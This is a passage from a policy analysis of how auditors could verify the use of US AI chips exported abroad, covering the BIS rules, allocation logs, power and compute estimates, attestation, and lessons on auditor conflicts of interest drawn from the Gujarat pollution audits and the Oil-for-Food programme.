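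The rule requires companies to supply several kinds of evidence, which Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) and National Law Review describe.

| Evidence | Who supplies it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-screening information | The data centre, to the exporter | Its KYC checks, including whether companies or people from the restricted countries own or control any customer |
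| Notice of later restrictions | The exporter, to the recipient, for shipments without a licence | That exceeding 12 million aggregate TPP needs authorisation, and that the recipient must follow BIS's KYC guidance |
| Recommender report | Whoever relies on the exemption, to BIS | The customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks made |
| Monthly report | The supplier of US-headquartered recipients in the five newly restricted countries, to BIS | Parties, their ultimate parents, destination, product, TPP, quantity and date |

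The most important item is the first, which requires an exporter to obtain the data centre's screening information and be able to produce it. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. An exporter therefore can't defend itself by saying that a Malaysian customer never told it who was renting the chips.

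But the data centre writes the evidence the exporter relies on, and none of the four items has to come from an independent auditor. A data centre could hire an auditor to examine its screening, which might reassure exporters, but the auditor would certify only that the data centre followed its procedure.

The rule's reach is also unsettled. BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its authority but has not passed Congress. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS also maintains that an older control, from 2023, has always applied when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. An auditor would therefore do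 better to certify who rented how many chips than to certify that the arrangement was legal.

### Comparing the use with the business

The cheapest check is whether a declared use makes sense for the company declaring it. An auditor can compare the declaration with company registers, accounts, staff numbers and websites. This comparison would have raised doubts about Janford Realtor, the Florida property company that allegedly ordered AI chips for customers in Asia. The size of the order matters too, since a hospital that orders 20 servers to read scans is easier to believe than one that orders 1,000.

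Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters make this comparison before a sale, and that cloud providers do the same for their customers if cloud access comes under the export rules. The November rule has since brought much of it under them. The comparison is of little use for the cloud provider itself, because renting out computing power is consistent with any use of the chips. The auditor has to apply the comparison to the provider's customers instead.

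A plausible business does not establish what a company's chips do. ByteDance, for instance, runs TikTok's recommendations and also develops chatbots, so renting chips for either purpose would fit its business. The exemption covers only chips used exclusively for recommendation systems, and a register of companies does not show whether the chips meet that condition.

### Allocation and billing logs

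A cloud provider has records of which customer had which servers, because its software assigns them and its accounts department bills for them. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking these records in what they call a compute provisioning audit. They rate its effectiveness "medium" and describe it as novel and relatively invasive.

Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 1,024 H200s in 128 servers. In a 30-day month its logs show the following:

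| Customer | Servers | Chips | TPP, millions | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a Chinese online retailer | 63 | 504 | 7.98 | 49% |
| B, a Singaporean software company | 38 | 304 | 4.81 | 30% |
| C, a Malaysian university | 18 | 144 | 2.28 | 14% |
| None (spare) | 9 | 72 | 1.14 | 7% |

The auditor first checks that the logs are complete. In 30 days, 1,024 chips provide 737,280 chip-hours, and each should be logged to a customer, a repair or a spare server. The auditor then compares the logs with invoices, and the invoices with payments in the operator's bank statements. The statements should come directly from the bank. An operator could delete a secret customer from the logs, but the customer's payment might still appear in the bank account, perhaps under a name that is not on any invoice.

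If the records are sound, they establish how many chips each customer could use. On these figures, only customer A, with just under 8 million TPP, counts towards the new threshold. It has slightly less than half the site, so it would not be the main user under the older control.

Now suppose that B secretly belongs to A's parent company. Together they have 808 chips, with 12.8 million TPP and 79 percent of the site, which puts the data centre over both limits. The logs are the same as before, but whether the site complies now depends on who owns B. An auditor would have to establish that from company registers and ownership records, possibly in several countries. If B belonged to an unrelated Chinese group, even an auditor with perfect information might be unable to tell whether the site complies, because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes, the rule does not make clear whether to add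 together the access of separate restricted customers.

B might also be independent and resell its computing power to A, or train models for A. B holds the records of this, and the data centre may have no right to see them. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, getting them may mean amending the data centre's contracts with its customers, or the customers' contracts with their own clients. An auditor should read the contracts before the visit, since an operator can't hand over information it has no right to collect.

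### Power data

An inspector can use electricity readings to check whether the logs are true. At roughly 10 kW each, the 128 servers would draw about 1.3 MW at full load, excluding cooling. If the logs list nine servers as spares but the meters on their racks show them drawing close to 90 kW all month, those servers were in use.

Rack meters belong to the operator, who could alter the readings. The electricity company's bill is more independent, but it covers the whole building, so the power used by nine busy servers could be too small to notice beside that of the cooling and other customers. The bill is more useful for detecting large discrepancies, such as a site that reports 1,000 busy servers but uses only enough power for 300. Outsiders may soon have more of this data in Malaysia, where the trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according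 to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

An inspector can also get hints about the type of work from power readings. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. A chatbot's power use follows its users' activity, with a lull at night. But an operator can disguise the pattern by making idle chips do pointless arithmetic, and a military chatbot could show the same lull at night as a commercial one.

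### How much the chips computed

An auditor can combine the number of chips with how busy they were to estimate the total amount of computing. For the Malaysian site, suppose that the chips ran at an average of 40 percent of their peak speed for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds. The H200's peak rate for 16-bit numbers then gives:

operations = chips × peak rate × average use × seconds

= 1,024 × (989.5 × 10^12) × 0.40 × 2,592,000

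≈ 1.05 × 10^24

The 10^24 figure depends on how the auditor measured the 40 percent and on the number format. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports "utilisation" as the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data can therefore show a high figure while doing little arithmetic. If the auditor took the 40 percent from that tool, 10^24 would be closer to an upper limit than an estimate. An H200 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so at the same 40 percent the chips would perform about 2.1 × 10^24 8-bit operations.

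Even at full speed, the chips on this site could have performed only 2.6 × 10^24 16-bit operations in that month, so a customer's claim to have used them that month to train a model that needed 10^25 operations would be false.

An inspector can tell almost nothing about the chips' purpose from the month's total computing, because the same total could come from training models or running them, for a bank or for an intelligence agency. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, so the month's computing would be enough to train three such models. It would also be enough for a model with 70 billion parameters to process about 7.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words), at roughly two operations per parameter for each token.

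The total also can't show compliance with the November rule, because the rule limits the computing capacity a customer can access, regardless of how much the customer uses. A Chinese company that ran 700 H200s at full speed all month would perform about 1.8 × 10^24 operations, 70 percent more than this entire site, yet its aggregate TPP of 11.1 million would be under the limit. Another with access to 800 H200s would be over the limit even if it barely used them. An auditor checking compliance needs the allocation logs. The total is more useful for finding work missing from those logs.

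### Checking the program itself

More ambitious proposals would let a verifier check which programs ran without seeing the customer's secrets. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which keeps a job's data encrypted in memory so that even the data centre's staff can't read it. These chips can extend attestation, the signed proof of a chip's identity, to the software that started the job. The chip signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, and the verifier checks that fingerprint against a list.

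Signed fingerprints of software work well if the verifier already knows the program. If BIS approved a particular recommender system, they could show that a set of chips loaded that system and no other. If the program is unknown, the verifier learns only that it is not on the list of known programs. General-purpose software causes a different problem, because an approved training program can train a model on any data the customer gives it. Confidential computing also hides a forbidden job from the operator, who might otherwise have noticed it.

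*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) surveys a wider set of methods for verifying rules that states might agree on for large-scale AI. Of its six layers of verification, one is built into the chips, two use separate devices outside the chips, and three rely on people. The methods include hardware-signed certificates of workloads, devices that tap the network between servers, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use.

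Another is partial re-execution, in which a verifier repeats part of a job to see whether it gives the declared result. For a training run it would work roughly like this:

1. **Registration.** During training, the customer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and registers fingerprints of the copies, the code and the data.
2. **Selection.** Afterwards, the verifier picks some of the intervals at random.
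3. **Repetition.** On a computer that the verifier trusts, the registered code starts from the copy saved at the beginning of each chosen interval and processes the same data.
4. **Comparison.** If the result matches the copy saved at the end of the interval, the declared work explains that interval.

The sampling formula for missing servers applies here too. If a customer divided its run into 1,000 intervals and lied about 20 of them, the verifier would have to repeat 138 intervals, about 14 percent of the original computing, to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one lie. If the run had filled the Malaysian site for a month, checking it would take the same site a little over four days.

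Rounding complicates the comparison. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding, so two runs of the same computation may not match exactly even if the customer is honest. The verifier has to fix the order of the arithmetic or accept small differences, which a dishonest customer could try to exploit. Baker and colleagues devote an appendix to reproducing a model's output exactly.

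Re-execution covers only the jobs that a customer declares. Comparing the computing those jobs required with the total the site performed can help reveal undeclared ones. If the declared jobs account for 9 × 10^23 operations and the site performed 1.05 × 10^24, 1.5 × 10^23 are unexplained, about half the computing used to train GPT-3. The gap may come from failed runs or an inaccurate utilisation figure, but the auditor can ask about it.

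Few of these methods are ready for a data centre in 2026, and Baker and colleagues treat many parts of them as open research problems. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. That may be true for states that have agreed to admit each other's inspectors, but a commercial auditor has only the access that a contract or licence condition grants. Cloud customers would probably also object to an outsider reading their code.

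Even a complete record of every program would not show what the programs were for. A verifier could confirm that a customer trained a language model on a particular collection of text and still not know who would use it. People involved in the work are often a better source for this. An engineer may know that the real client is a military laboratory even though the contract names a software company. This is a good reason for Baker and colleagues to include whistleblower programmes among their methods.

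### G42's assurances

Assurance about how chips are used can rest on commitments and controls, as it does at G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The two companies signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, developed in consultation with the US and Emirati governments, that commits them to standards on security, responsible AI and compliance with trade law. G42 later set up a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 of computing power equivalent to as many as 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

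An auditor could test much of such a framework by trying to enter the building without permission, checking which employees can assign servers, and following a sample of customers through the screening process. Good results would support a claim that the controls worked when tested, but they would not establish whether an approved customer then used the chips for a forbidden purpose. The controls affect that only indirectly, by keeping some customers out.

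The November rule may make this kind of assurance more valuable. According to Holland & Knight, chips for the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. When BIS no longer reviews each shipment to a company, it relies more on that company's own controls, so regular independent tests of those controls would be more useful than a single review before approval.

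### Wording a certificate

A careful certificate gives the dates, names the source of each record and separates what the auditor tested from what somebody declared. It should not state that "the chips at this site are in permitted use", because that covers every job and every customer at all hours, which no auditor could have observed. It leaves the legal conclusion to BIS, especially while the meaning of the November rule is in dispute.

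For the Malaysian site, an auditor who had visited in early December could write:

> On 3 December 2026 we counted 128 servers at [address]. After arriving, we chose 30 of them at random and read the serial numbers of their 240 chips electronically. All 240 matched the list that the server builder sent us. If 11 or more of the 128 servers had contained the wrong chips, a sample of this size would have had at least a 95 percent chance of including one of them. The allocation logs and invoices that the operator gave us for 1 to 30 November 2026 list three customers, with 504, 304 and 144 chips, and nine spare servers. The invoices agree with the logs and with bank statements that we obtained from [bank]. The operator's rack meters, which we did not test, show the spare servers drawing only idle power. The operator told us that the customer with 504 chips, which have a combined TPP of 7,979,328,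 has its headquarters in China. We searched the company registers of Singapore and Malaysia and found no Chinese owner of the other two customers. We did not trace ownership beyond those registers or examine the customers' own customers. From the operator's utilisation readings, we estimate that the chips performed no more than about 1.05 × 10^24 16-bit operations during the month. This figure is not evidence of what the computing was for. We did not examine any customer's programs, data or models. We attach each customer's written declaration of use, which we have not confirmed. We give no opinion on whether any use was permitted, whether any transaction needed a licence, or what happened at the site at any other time.

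## Does it matter who chooses and pays the verifier?

A dishonest auditor could sign the same certificate after finding that only 232 of the 240 chips matched. The temptation is strongest when the operator has hired the auditor. A firm that reports missing chips may lose that client and other importers who hear about it, while a firm that passes everyone gets more work. Accountants use the term "audit shopping" for a client's search for an auditor who will give the answer it wants.

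Price competition also weakens inspections. An honest importer already knows where its chips are, so it needs only the certificate. It has little reason to pay for a check of 140 servers if another firm offers the same certificate after checking 30. A dishonest importer has even more reason to prefer the smaller check. A poor inspection harms the US government, which neither chose the auditor nor paid the fee.

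### Two arrangements for AI chips

Under the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the exporter chooses the laboratory that tests chips bound for China or Macau. BIS mentions the laboratory's fee but doesn't specify who pays it. Presumably the exporter does. The laboratory is not allowed to gain anything else from the sale, but it will probably want to test the exporter's next batch too.

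This conflict probably does limited harm. An exporter of ordinary H200s has nothing to hide from a speed test, and BIS could buy a second test of the same chips from another laboratory. The laboratory's independence matters more for AMD's MI325X, which is so close to the limit that a strict judgement about its highest clock speed could make the client lose the whole sale.

Grunewald and Onni Aarne propose that the importer hire a firm accredited by BIS to inspect the chips after delivery. The party most likely to divert the chips would therefore choose its own inspector. BIS could either make an audit a condition of a licence or create an exception that lets exporters ship without a licence if an approved auditor monitors the goods. The auditor's honesty would matter more under the exception, because the audit would partly replace BIS's own review of the sale.

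### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. The plant chose and paid the firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and waste water.

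The scheme's rules included several safeguards. The regulator certified the audit teams and reviewed them every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported.

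The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose plants at random for a new arrangement, which in the end covered 233 of them, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
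3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits are known as back-checks. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they were not competing with the auditors for clients.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks, half of the total, received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

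Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old arrangement. The researchers could then compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

| Measure | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
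| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

At plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that only 7 percent of particulate readings were over the limit, while the colleges that did the back-checks found 59 percent. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit because they had invented numbers that looked compliant without looking too good. If the cluster had come from plants saving money by cleaning up only as much as the law required, the colleges would have found it too, and they didn't.

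The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's own readings across the two years and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new arrangement. The result therefore can't be due to more honest firms volunteering for the trial.

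Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, which makes it possible to average different pollutants.) The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest readings reduced the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution.

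The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up in response to honest reports were the dirtiest ones, probably because they expected serious penalties. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of the regulator's actions were closure notices or orders to cut off utilities, compared with under 10 percent when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

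The trial can't show how much each part of the arrangement contributed, because every plant in the new scheme got all of them. One clue is that reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, although no randomized comparison supports that estimate. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the old average price, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. An unchecked auditor would have earned more by keeping the extra money and inventing the readings as before.

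### Competition among inspectors

A fixed price also does not remove the incentive to be lenient if the inspector hopes to sell the client something else. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Most such facilities are repair shops. The state controls the small test fee, but a satisfied driver may spend thousands of dollars there on servicing and repairs over the years.

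Shops with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Each extra competitor made less difference than the last, but the effect continued up to the sixth. New shops, which had few regular customers, became the most lenient when they faced competition. The study was observational, so shops in crowded areas might differ in other ways, but Bennett and colleagues found that differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain the result.

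Inspectors sometimes cheat by testing a clean car in place of the dirty one, a method similar to the one in the Super Micro indictment. A covert programme in Salt Lake City in 2001 caught nearly 10 percent of facilities doing this. New York made it harder for cars built since 1996, which shops now test by reading the car's own computer. Competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. This supports requiring chip auditors to submit evidence they can't easily invent, such as signed replies from the chips.

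Emissions results also cluster around legal limits. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its standard, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Owners are unlikely to have repaired so many cars so quickly. BIS could look for a similar pattern around the 12 million TPP threshold in its November rule on remote access. If auditors kept reporting Chinese customers with 11.9 million TPP, that would be worth checking, although an honest data centre might plan its business to stay just below the threshold. As in Gujarat, only back-checks could distinguish such planning from false reporting.

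Laws that require audits can also increase demand for poor ones. ProMarket describes how this sometimes happens under EU requirements for companies to have their accounts audited, mainly to the benefit of the accounting profession. Something similar may already happen in export compliance. An official at a semiconductor company told Senate investigators that audits of its distributors were "not difficult" and "scripted", according to the NYU discussion of compliance audits. The investigators wanted such companies to audit every distributor each year, which would mean many more audits but wouldn't necessarily make them harder to pass.

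An auditor's training affects results, as does who pays them. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) analysed thousands of audits of working conditions at suppliers in 66 countries. Suppliers improved more when the auditors were highly trained, especially if the companies buying from the suppliers took a cooperative approach. The study found associations, so better-run supply chains may simply attract better auditors. Trained auditors probably help by teaching willing factories how to comply, which wouldn't work with a smuggler. Chip auditors instead need training to recognise dummy servers and copied labels.

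### From factories to data centres

The same conflict of interest would arise at data centres, since the importer would hire the firm and could replace it. The Gujarat results suggest that the same firms would report more honestly if they depended less on the importer and expected someone to repeat their work. BIS can refuse future licences, a severe penalty for a company that needs chips, so an honest report of a violation should have consequences. But smugglers can offer a verifier far more than the few hundred dollars an auditor in Gujarat risked losing from one client.

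Let G be what an auditor gains from a false report, p the chance that somebody exposes it, and L what the auditor then loses. Lying doesn't pay if:

p × L > G

Suppose the Malaysian buyer offered the auditor $1 million, a small part of what its 40 missing servers were worth. If the lie could be exposed only by a back-check, with a 20 percent chance of catching it, L would have to exceed $5 million to deter the auditor. That is twice Grunewald's estimate of the yearly cost of auditing a million chips, so even a firm that did all this work would lose less than $5 million if it lost a year's income. A company like SGS also has its worldwide reputation to protect, but the inspector who takes the money may risk only a job, unless prosecutors can reach them.

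Chip auditors might also lie less often than the auditors in Gujarat, which would make them harder to catch. Back-checks would quickly expose a firm that falsified 29 percent of its readings, as auditors in Gujarat did under the old arrangement. If a chip auditor made 40 inspections a year and lied about five, back-checks on a random eight would have a 69 percent chance of covering at least one false report. If it lied about only one, the chance would be 20 percent.

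Many countries would have far fewer sites than factories, and perhaps only a handful of firms able to inspect them. This makes it easier for an importer to get to know every auditor, but it also allows BIS to draw a firm at random for each visit, which the Gujarat trial didn't do. At the rate Grunewald proposes, a site with about 7,100 chips would get three visits in six months on average. If BIS drew from four firms, an importer that had bribed one of them would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting it all three times. Random draws would protect less against bribery at a small site with one visit a year, where the importer would have a 1 in 4 chance of getting the bribed firm.

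A random draw would also help BIS compare firms. A firm that never finds a discrepancy may simply have honest clients if importers choose their own verifiers, but if BIS assigns the sites at random, every firm should find problems at about the same rate. If 5 percent of visits normally reveal an unexplained discrepancy, an honest firm would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding none in 60 visits.

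State-backed evaders are harder to deal with because a government that wants the chips can pressure an auditor's local staff, whoever pays the fee. In the NYU discussion, practitioners Brent Carlson and Michael Huneke note that the US Department of Homeland Security does not regard third-party audits as sufficient evidence about forced labour in China's Xinjiang region. They warn that the Commerce Department could take the same view of export-control audits in China. Beijing has also made it harder for its nationals to help foreign governments enforce their rules. Inspectors from another country would be under less pressure, but they would cost more and might not get visas.

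Better incentives also don't help an honest auditor spot a convincing replica. In Gujarat, auditors could measure the pollution with standard instruments if they wanted to. Unlike a polluting plant, a server can also be removed between the audit and a back-check ten days later, leaving it unclear whether the auditor lied. A chip back-check should therefore follow within a day or so, and the auditor should not know which visits BIS will repeat.

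### Remedies and their costs

Each of the usual remedies deals with a different part of the conflict.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Importers can't pick a lenient firm or drop a strict one | New inspectors have to learn each site, and more firms see its layout |
| Pooled fees | An importer can't withhold payment after a bad report | Someone has to collect and manage a levy |
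| Fixed prices | Firms can't win work by doing less of it | Too low a price invites skimping, and any fixed price weakens the incentive to find cheaper methods |
| Rotation | Relationships between firm and client end, and the next firm may find what the last one missed | Repeated start-up costs, and the client may still choose the successor |
| Back-checks | A false report may come to light | More inspections, more disruption for honest operators, and a need for independent staff |
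| Liability | A firm or inspector has more to lose | Higher insurance costs and fees, fewer small firms, and difficulty enforcing judgments abroad |
| Public accreditation | Unqualified firms can't enter, and approved ones have a status to lose | Staff to vet and supervise firms, and less choice if the requirements are too strict |

Assignment, payment and back-checks work best together. If a pool pays the fee but the importer chooses the firm, the importer can still shop for leniency. If BIS back-checks firms that importers choose, a reputation for leniency can still attract business whenever the checks miss something. If BIS assigns firms at random but lets importers negotiate the fee, they can bargain it down below the cost of a proper inspection.

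Back-checks would not add much to the cost. Repeating a fifth of the inspections would raise the higher estimate for a million chips from $12.6 million a year to about $15.1 million, or $15 per chip. The owner of the 8,000 chips in the Malaysian example would pay about $120,000 a year into the pool. The owner of a single 72-chip rack would pay about $1,100, much less than the cost of one visit, so large sites would subsidise inspections of small ones. BIS might need new powers from Congress to collect the levy. Alternatively, BIS could choose the firm and set the price, and let the importer pay.

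Rotation alone is a weaker remedy. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, because the plant could hire another accommodating firm. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, testified in favour of compulsory rotation of financial auditors, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs a long time to learn the client's business. Auditing a cloud provider's contracts and customers takes more such learning than counting its servers, so BIS could assign an auditor to the contracts and customers for two years but draw again for each server count.

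BIS would also have to restrict the other services that auditors sell. Otherwise the inspection fee would have little influence on the auditor, as at New York repair shops. Grunewald suggests the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms as possible auditors, and a cloud company may pay such a firm far more for tax advice than for an inspection. Sarbanes-Oxley limits the services that financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and BIS could apply a similar limit to an importer and its affiliates. This would leave fewer firms to choose from, since the largest ones probably have the most clients to give up.

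Some companies use their own employees as auditors instead of outside firms. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways of sourcing auditors at a global clothing brand and found that the brand's own employees recorded more violations. But a clothing brand buys from the factories it inspects and has reason to want their faults on record, while a chip seller would be inspecting its customers and may have less reason to record violations.

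### Approved plans and penalties

Grunewald proposes that BIS supervise the verification firms to address the conflict. The bureau would accredit them and approve their audit plans, and it could penalise firms that failed to carry out their plans. Firms that met the standards would compete to provide the service most efficiently. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three people could set up the programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it.

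Gujarat's regulator already had some of these powers. It certified the auditors, prescribed the number of visits and the format of the report, and could strike firms off, but auditors still invented readings because their work was rarely checked. BIS would have the same problem if it approved a plan to inspect 140 servers, received a report that all 140 were in order, and accepted it without checking it.

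Plan approval could work better for chips, because BIS can demand evidence that is hard to fake. The regulator in Gujarat received numbers that an auditor could make up at a desk. BIS could require a signed reply from every chip in the sample, including a random number that BIS sends after the auditor arrives. An auditor could not then skip the visit or invent the results without access to the real chips. The plan would also set a minimum amount of work, which would limit how far firms could cut their prices. BIS could ask firms to report their fees. Low market prices were an early sign of trouble in Gujarat, and a $3,000 bid for a job that needs eight days of inspectors' time should raise the same suspicion.

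Signed replies would be less useful for Hopper chips such as the H200, for which Nvidia's monitoring software offers no attestation, and of no use for servers still in boxes. In those cases, BIS would still depend on the auditor's word or on back-checks. Repeating a fifth of 840 annual inspections would mean 168 visits. If two officers spent four days on each, the visits would occupy about six people full time, which is all the staff in Grunewald's lower estimate for running the programme. BIS could instead hire engineering colleges to do the back-checks, as the researchers did in Gujarat, provided the colleges did not also compete for audits.

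BIS's recent record and limited resources suggest that it may find it easier to accredit firms than to supervise them. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that BIS was not effectively monitoring some of its own checks on exports to China and Hong Kong, although Salehi, a lawyer and former inspector general, notes that BIS accepted the recommendations and is working on corrections. Avellar and Grunewald think that even the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in 2027 would not fully close its resource gap.

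The proposal's competition among verifiers may produce cheaper and better methods, as Grunewald expects, but it is also a risk because importers would choose the winners and have little reason to reward the firm that finds the most missing chips. New companies specialising in chip audits might bring the best technology, but in New York the new entrants were the most lenient. Limiting the market to a few well-known firms would not be enough either. Duflo and colleagues think concentrated markets give auditors more reason to protect their reputations, but add that recent American experience shows this doesn't keep reports reliable without a regulator's oversight.

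BIS could keep verifiers competing for work but judge them itself. Firms would bid for a place on an approved panel, and BIS would draw one for each visit, giving more visits to firms whose reports matched the back-checks and whose methods cost less. A firm with a better way to detect replicas would then gain work by using it. Grunewald's scheme would need only a modest change, because a BIS licence condition that requires the importer to have an auditor could also require it to accept the one BIS draws.

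## What goes wrong when a verifier's certificate releases money?

Even an auditor BIS chose at random would come under pressure if a payment depended on the report. Such payments are common in international trade. Under a letter of credit, for example, the buyer's bank promises to pay the seller once the seller hands over certain documents. The bank checks these documents but never sees the goods, so it may require that they include an inspection company's certificate.

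| Use of the certificate | Who relies on it | What the interested parties want |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing escrowed money, which a neutral party holds until delivery | The holder of the money | The seller wants a quick certificate, and so does a buyer who is colluding |
| Meeting the terms of a letter of credit | The bank | The seller wants wording that matches the bank's terms |
| Setting an import duty | The customs service | The importer wants a low value |
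| Supporting a loan | The lender | The borrower wants a high count and a high value |

A seller who can't get paid without an inspection will bring the goods to the inspector, even if the inspector has no legal power to search a warehouse. But the seller also has a reason to rush, mislead or bribe the inspector, and the payer may treat the certificate as proof of things the inspector never examined.

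### How Oil-for-Food payments worked

The fullest precedent is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, which ran from 1996 to 2003. UN sanctions had stopped Iraq from exporting oil for six years. The programme let it sell oil again, but buyers had to pay into an escrow account that the UN controlled. Saddam Hussein's government had no access to this account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*. The money paid for food, medicine and other approved goods. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005). The committee, led by former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, investigated corruption in the programme.

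The Office of the Iraq Programme's *Authentication*, the UN's instructions to suppliers, and the office's notes on payment describe how a supplier got its money:

1. **Approval.** The UN Secretariat or the Security Council's sanctions committee approved a list of goods and issued an approval letter.
2. **Letter of credit.** The UN's bank, Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP), promised to pay the supplier on certain conditions.
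3. **Inspection.** The supplier sent the goods to the border crossing named in its approval letter. Inspectors from a private company compared them with the letter, the invoice and the packing list.
4. **Confirmation.** The UN used the inspectors' findings to prepare a confirmation of arrival, which it sent to the bank.
5. **Payment.** BNP checked the supplier's other documents against the letter of credit and paid.

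The inspectors also took samples of some goods, and other UN staff inside Iraq observed how the goods were distributed. If a lorry used the wrong crossing or arrived after the approval letter had expired, the inspectors would not authenticate its cargo and the supplier could not collect payment on time. Suppliers therefore had a strong reason to seek out the inspectors, who needed to cover only four crossings, later five.

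The Office of the Iraq Programme explains that the bank received the confirmation directly from the UN, so the supplier had no chance to alter it. The January 2026 rule on H200s offers weaker protection against tampering, because the exporter receives the laboratory's certificate and files it with BIS.

### What the inspectors never checked

Authentication established that approved goods had arrived. The instructions to suppliers covered approved items, crossings, dates and documents, but not whether the price was fair. Staff at the UN's programme office told US auditors that no UN resolution had given them the task of assessing prices, and that they had never held up a contract over price alone (Defense Contract Audit Agency and Defense Contract Management Agency, *Report on the Pricing Evaluation of Contracts Awarded*, 2003).

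Iraq exploited the gap by charging suppliers, from mid-1999, for transport inside the country, often far more than the transport cost. From mid-2000 it also demanded a kickback of about 10 percent on nearly every contract, frequently under the name "after-sales service". Suppliers raised their prices to cover the kickback. Suppose a supplier sold Iraq wheat worth $2 million for $2.2 million and paid the extra $200,000 into an Iraqi-controlled account abroad. An inspector would truthfully certify that all the wheat had arrived, and the bank would pay the supplier $2.2 million from the UN's escrow account, including the money for the kickback.

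The Independent Inquiry Committee found kickbacks worth about $1.55 billion on the contracts of 2,253 companies. Some companies may not have known, because agents made the payments. The US auditors examined 759 contracts that the UN had approved but suppliers had not yet delivered, and found signs of overpricing in 48 percent of them and in 87 percent of the food contracts. These percentages are rough because the auditors did not draw the contracts at random and, for many goods, compared old prices with current ones. Only five of the 759 contracts openly listed an after-sales service charge, so even a careful reader would rarely have seen the kickbacks.

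A chip inspector could leave the same gap by counting servers without checking what the buyer paid. A price far above the manufacturer's usual one might mean the buyer plans to resell the servers in a country where they are scarce.

### How the UN chose its inspectors

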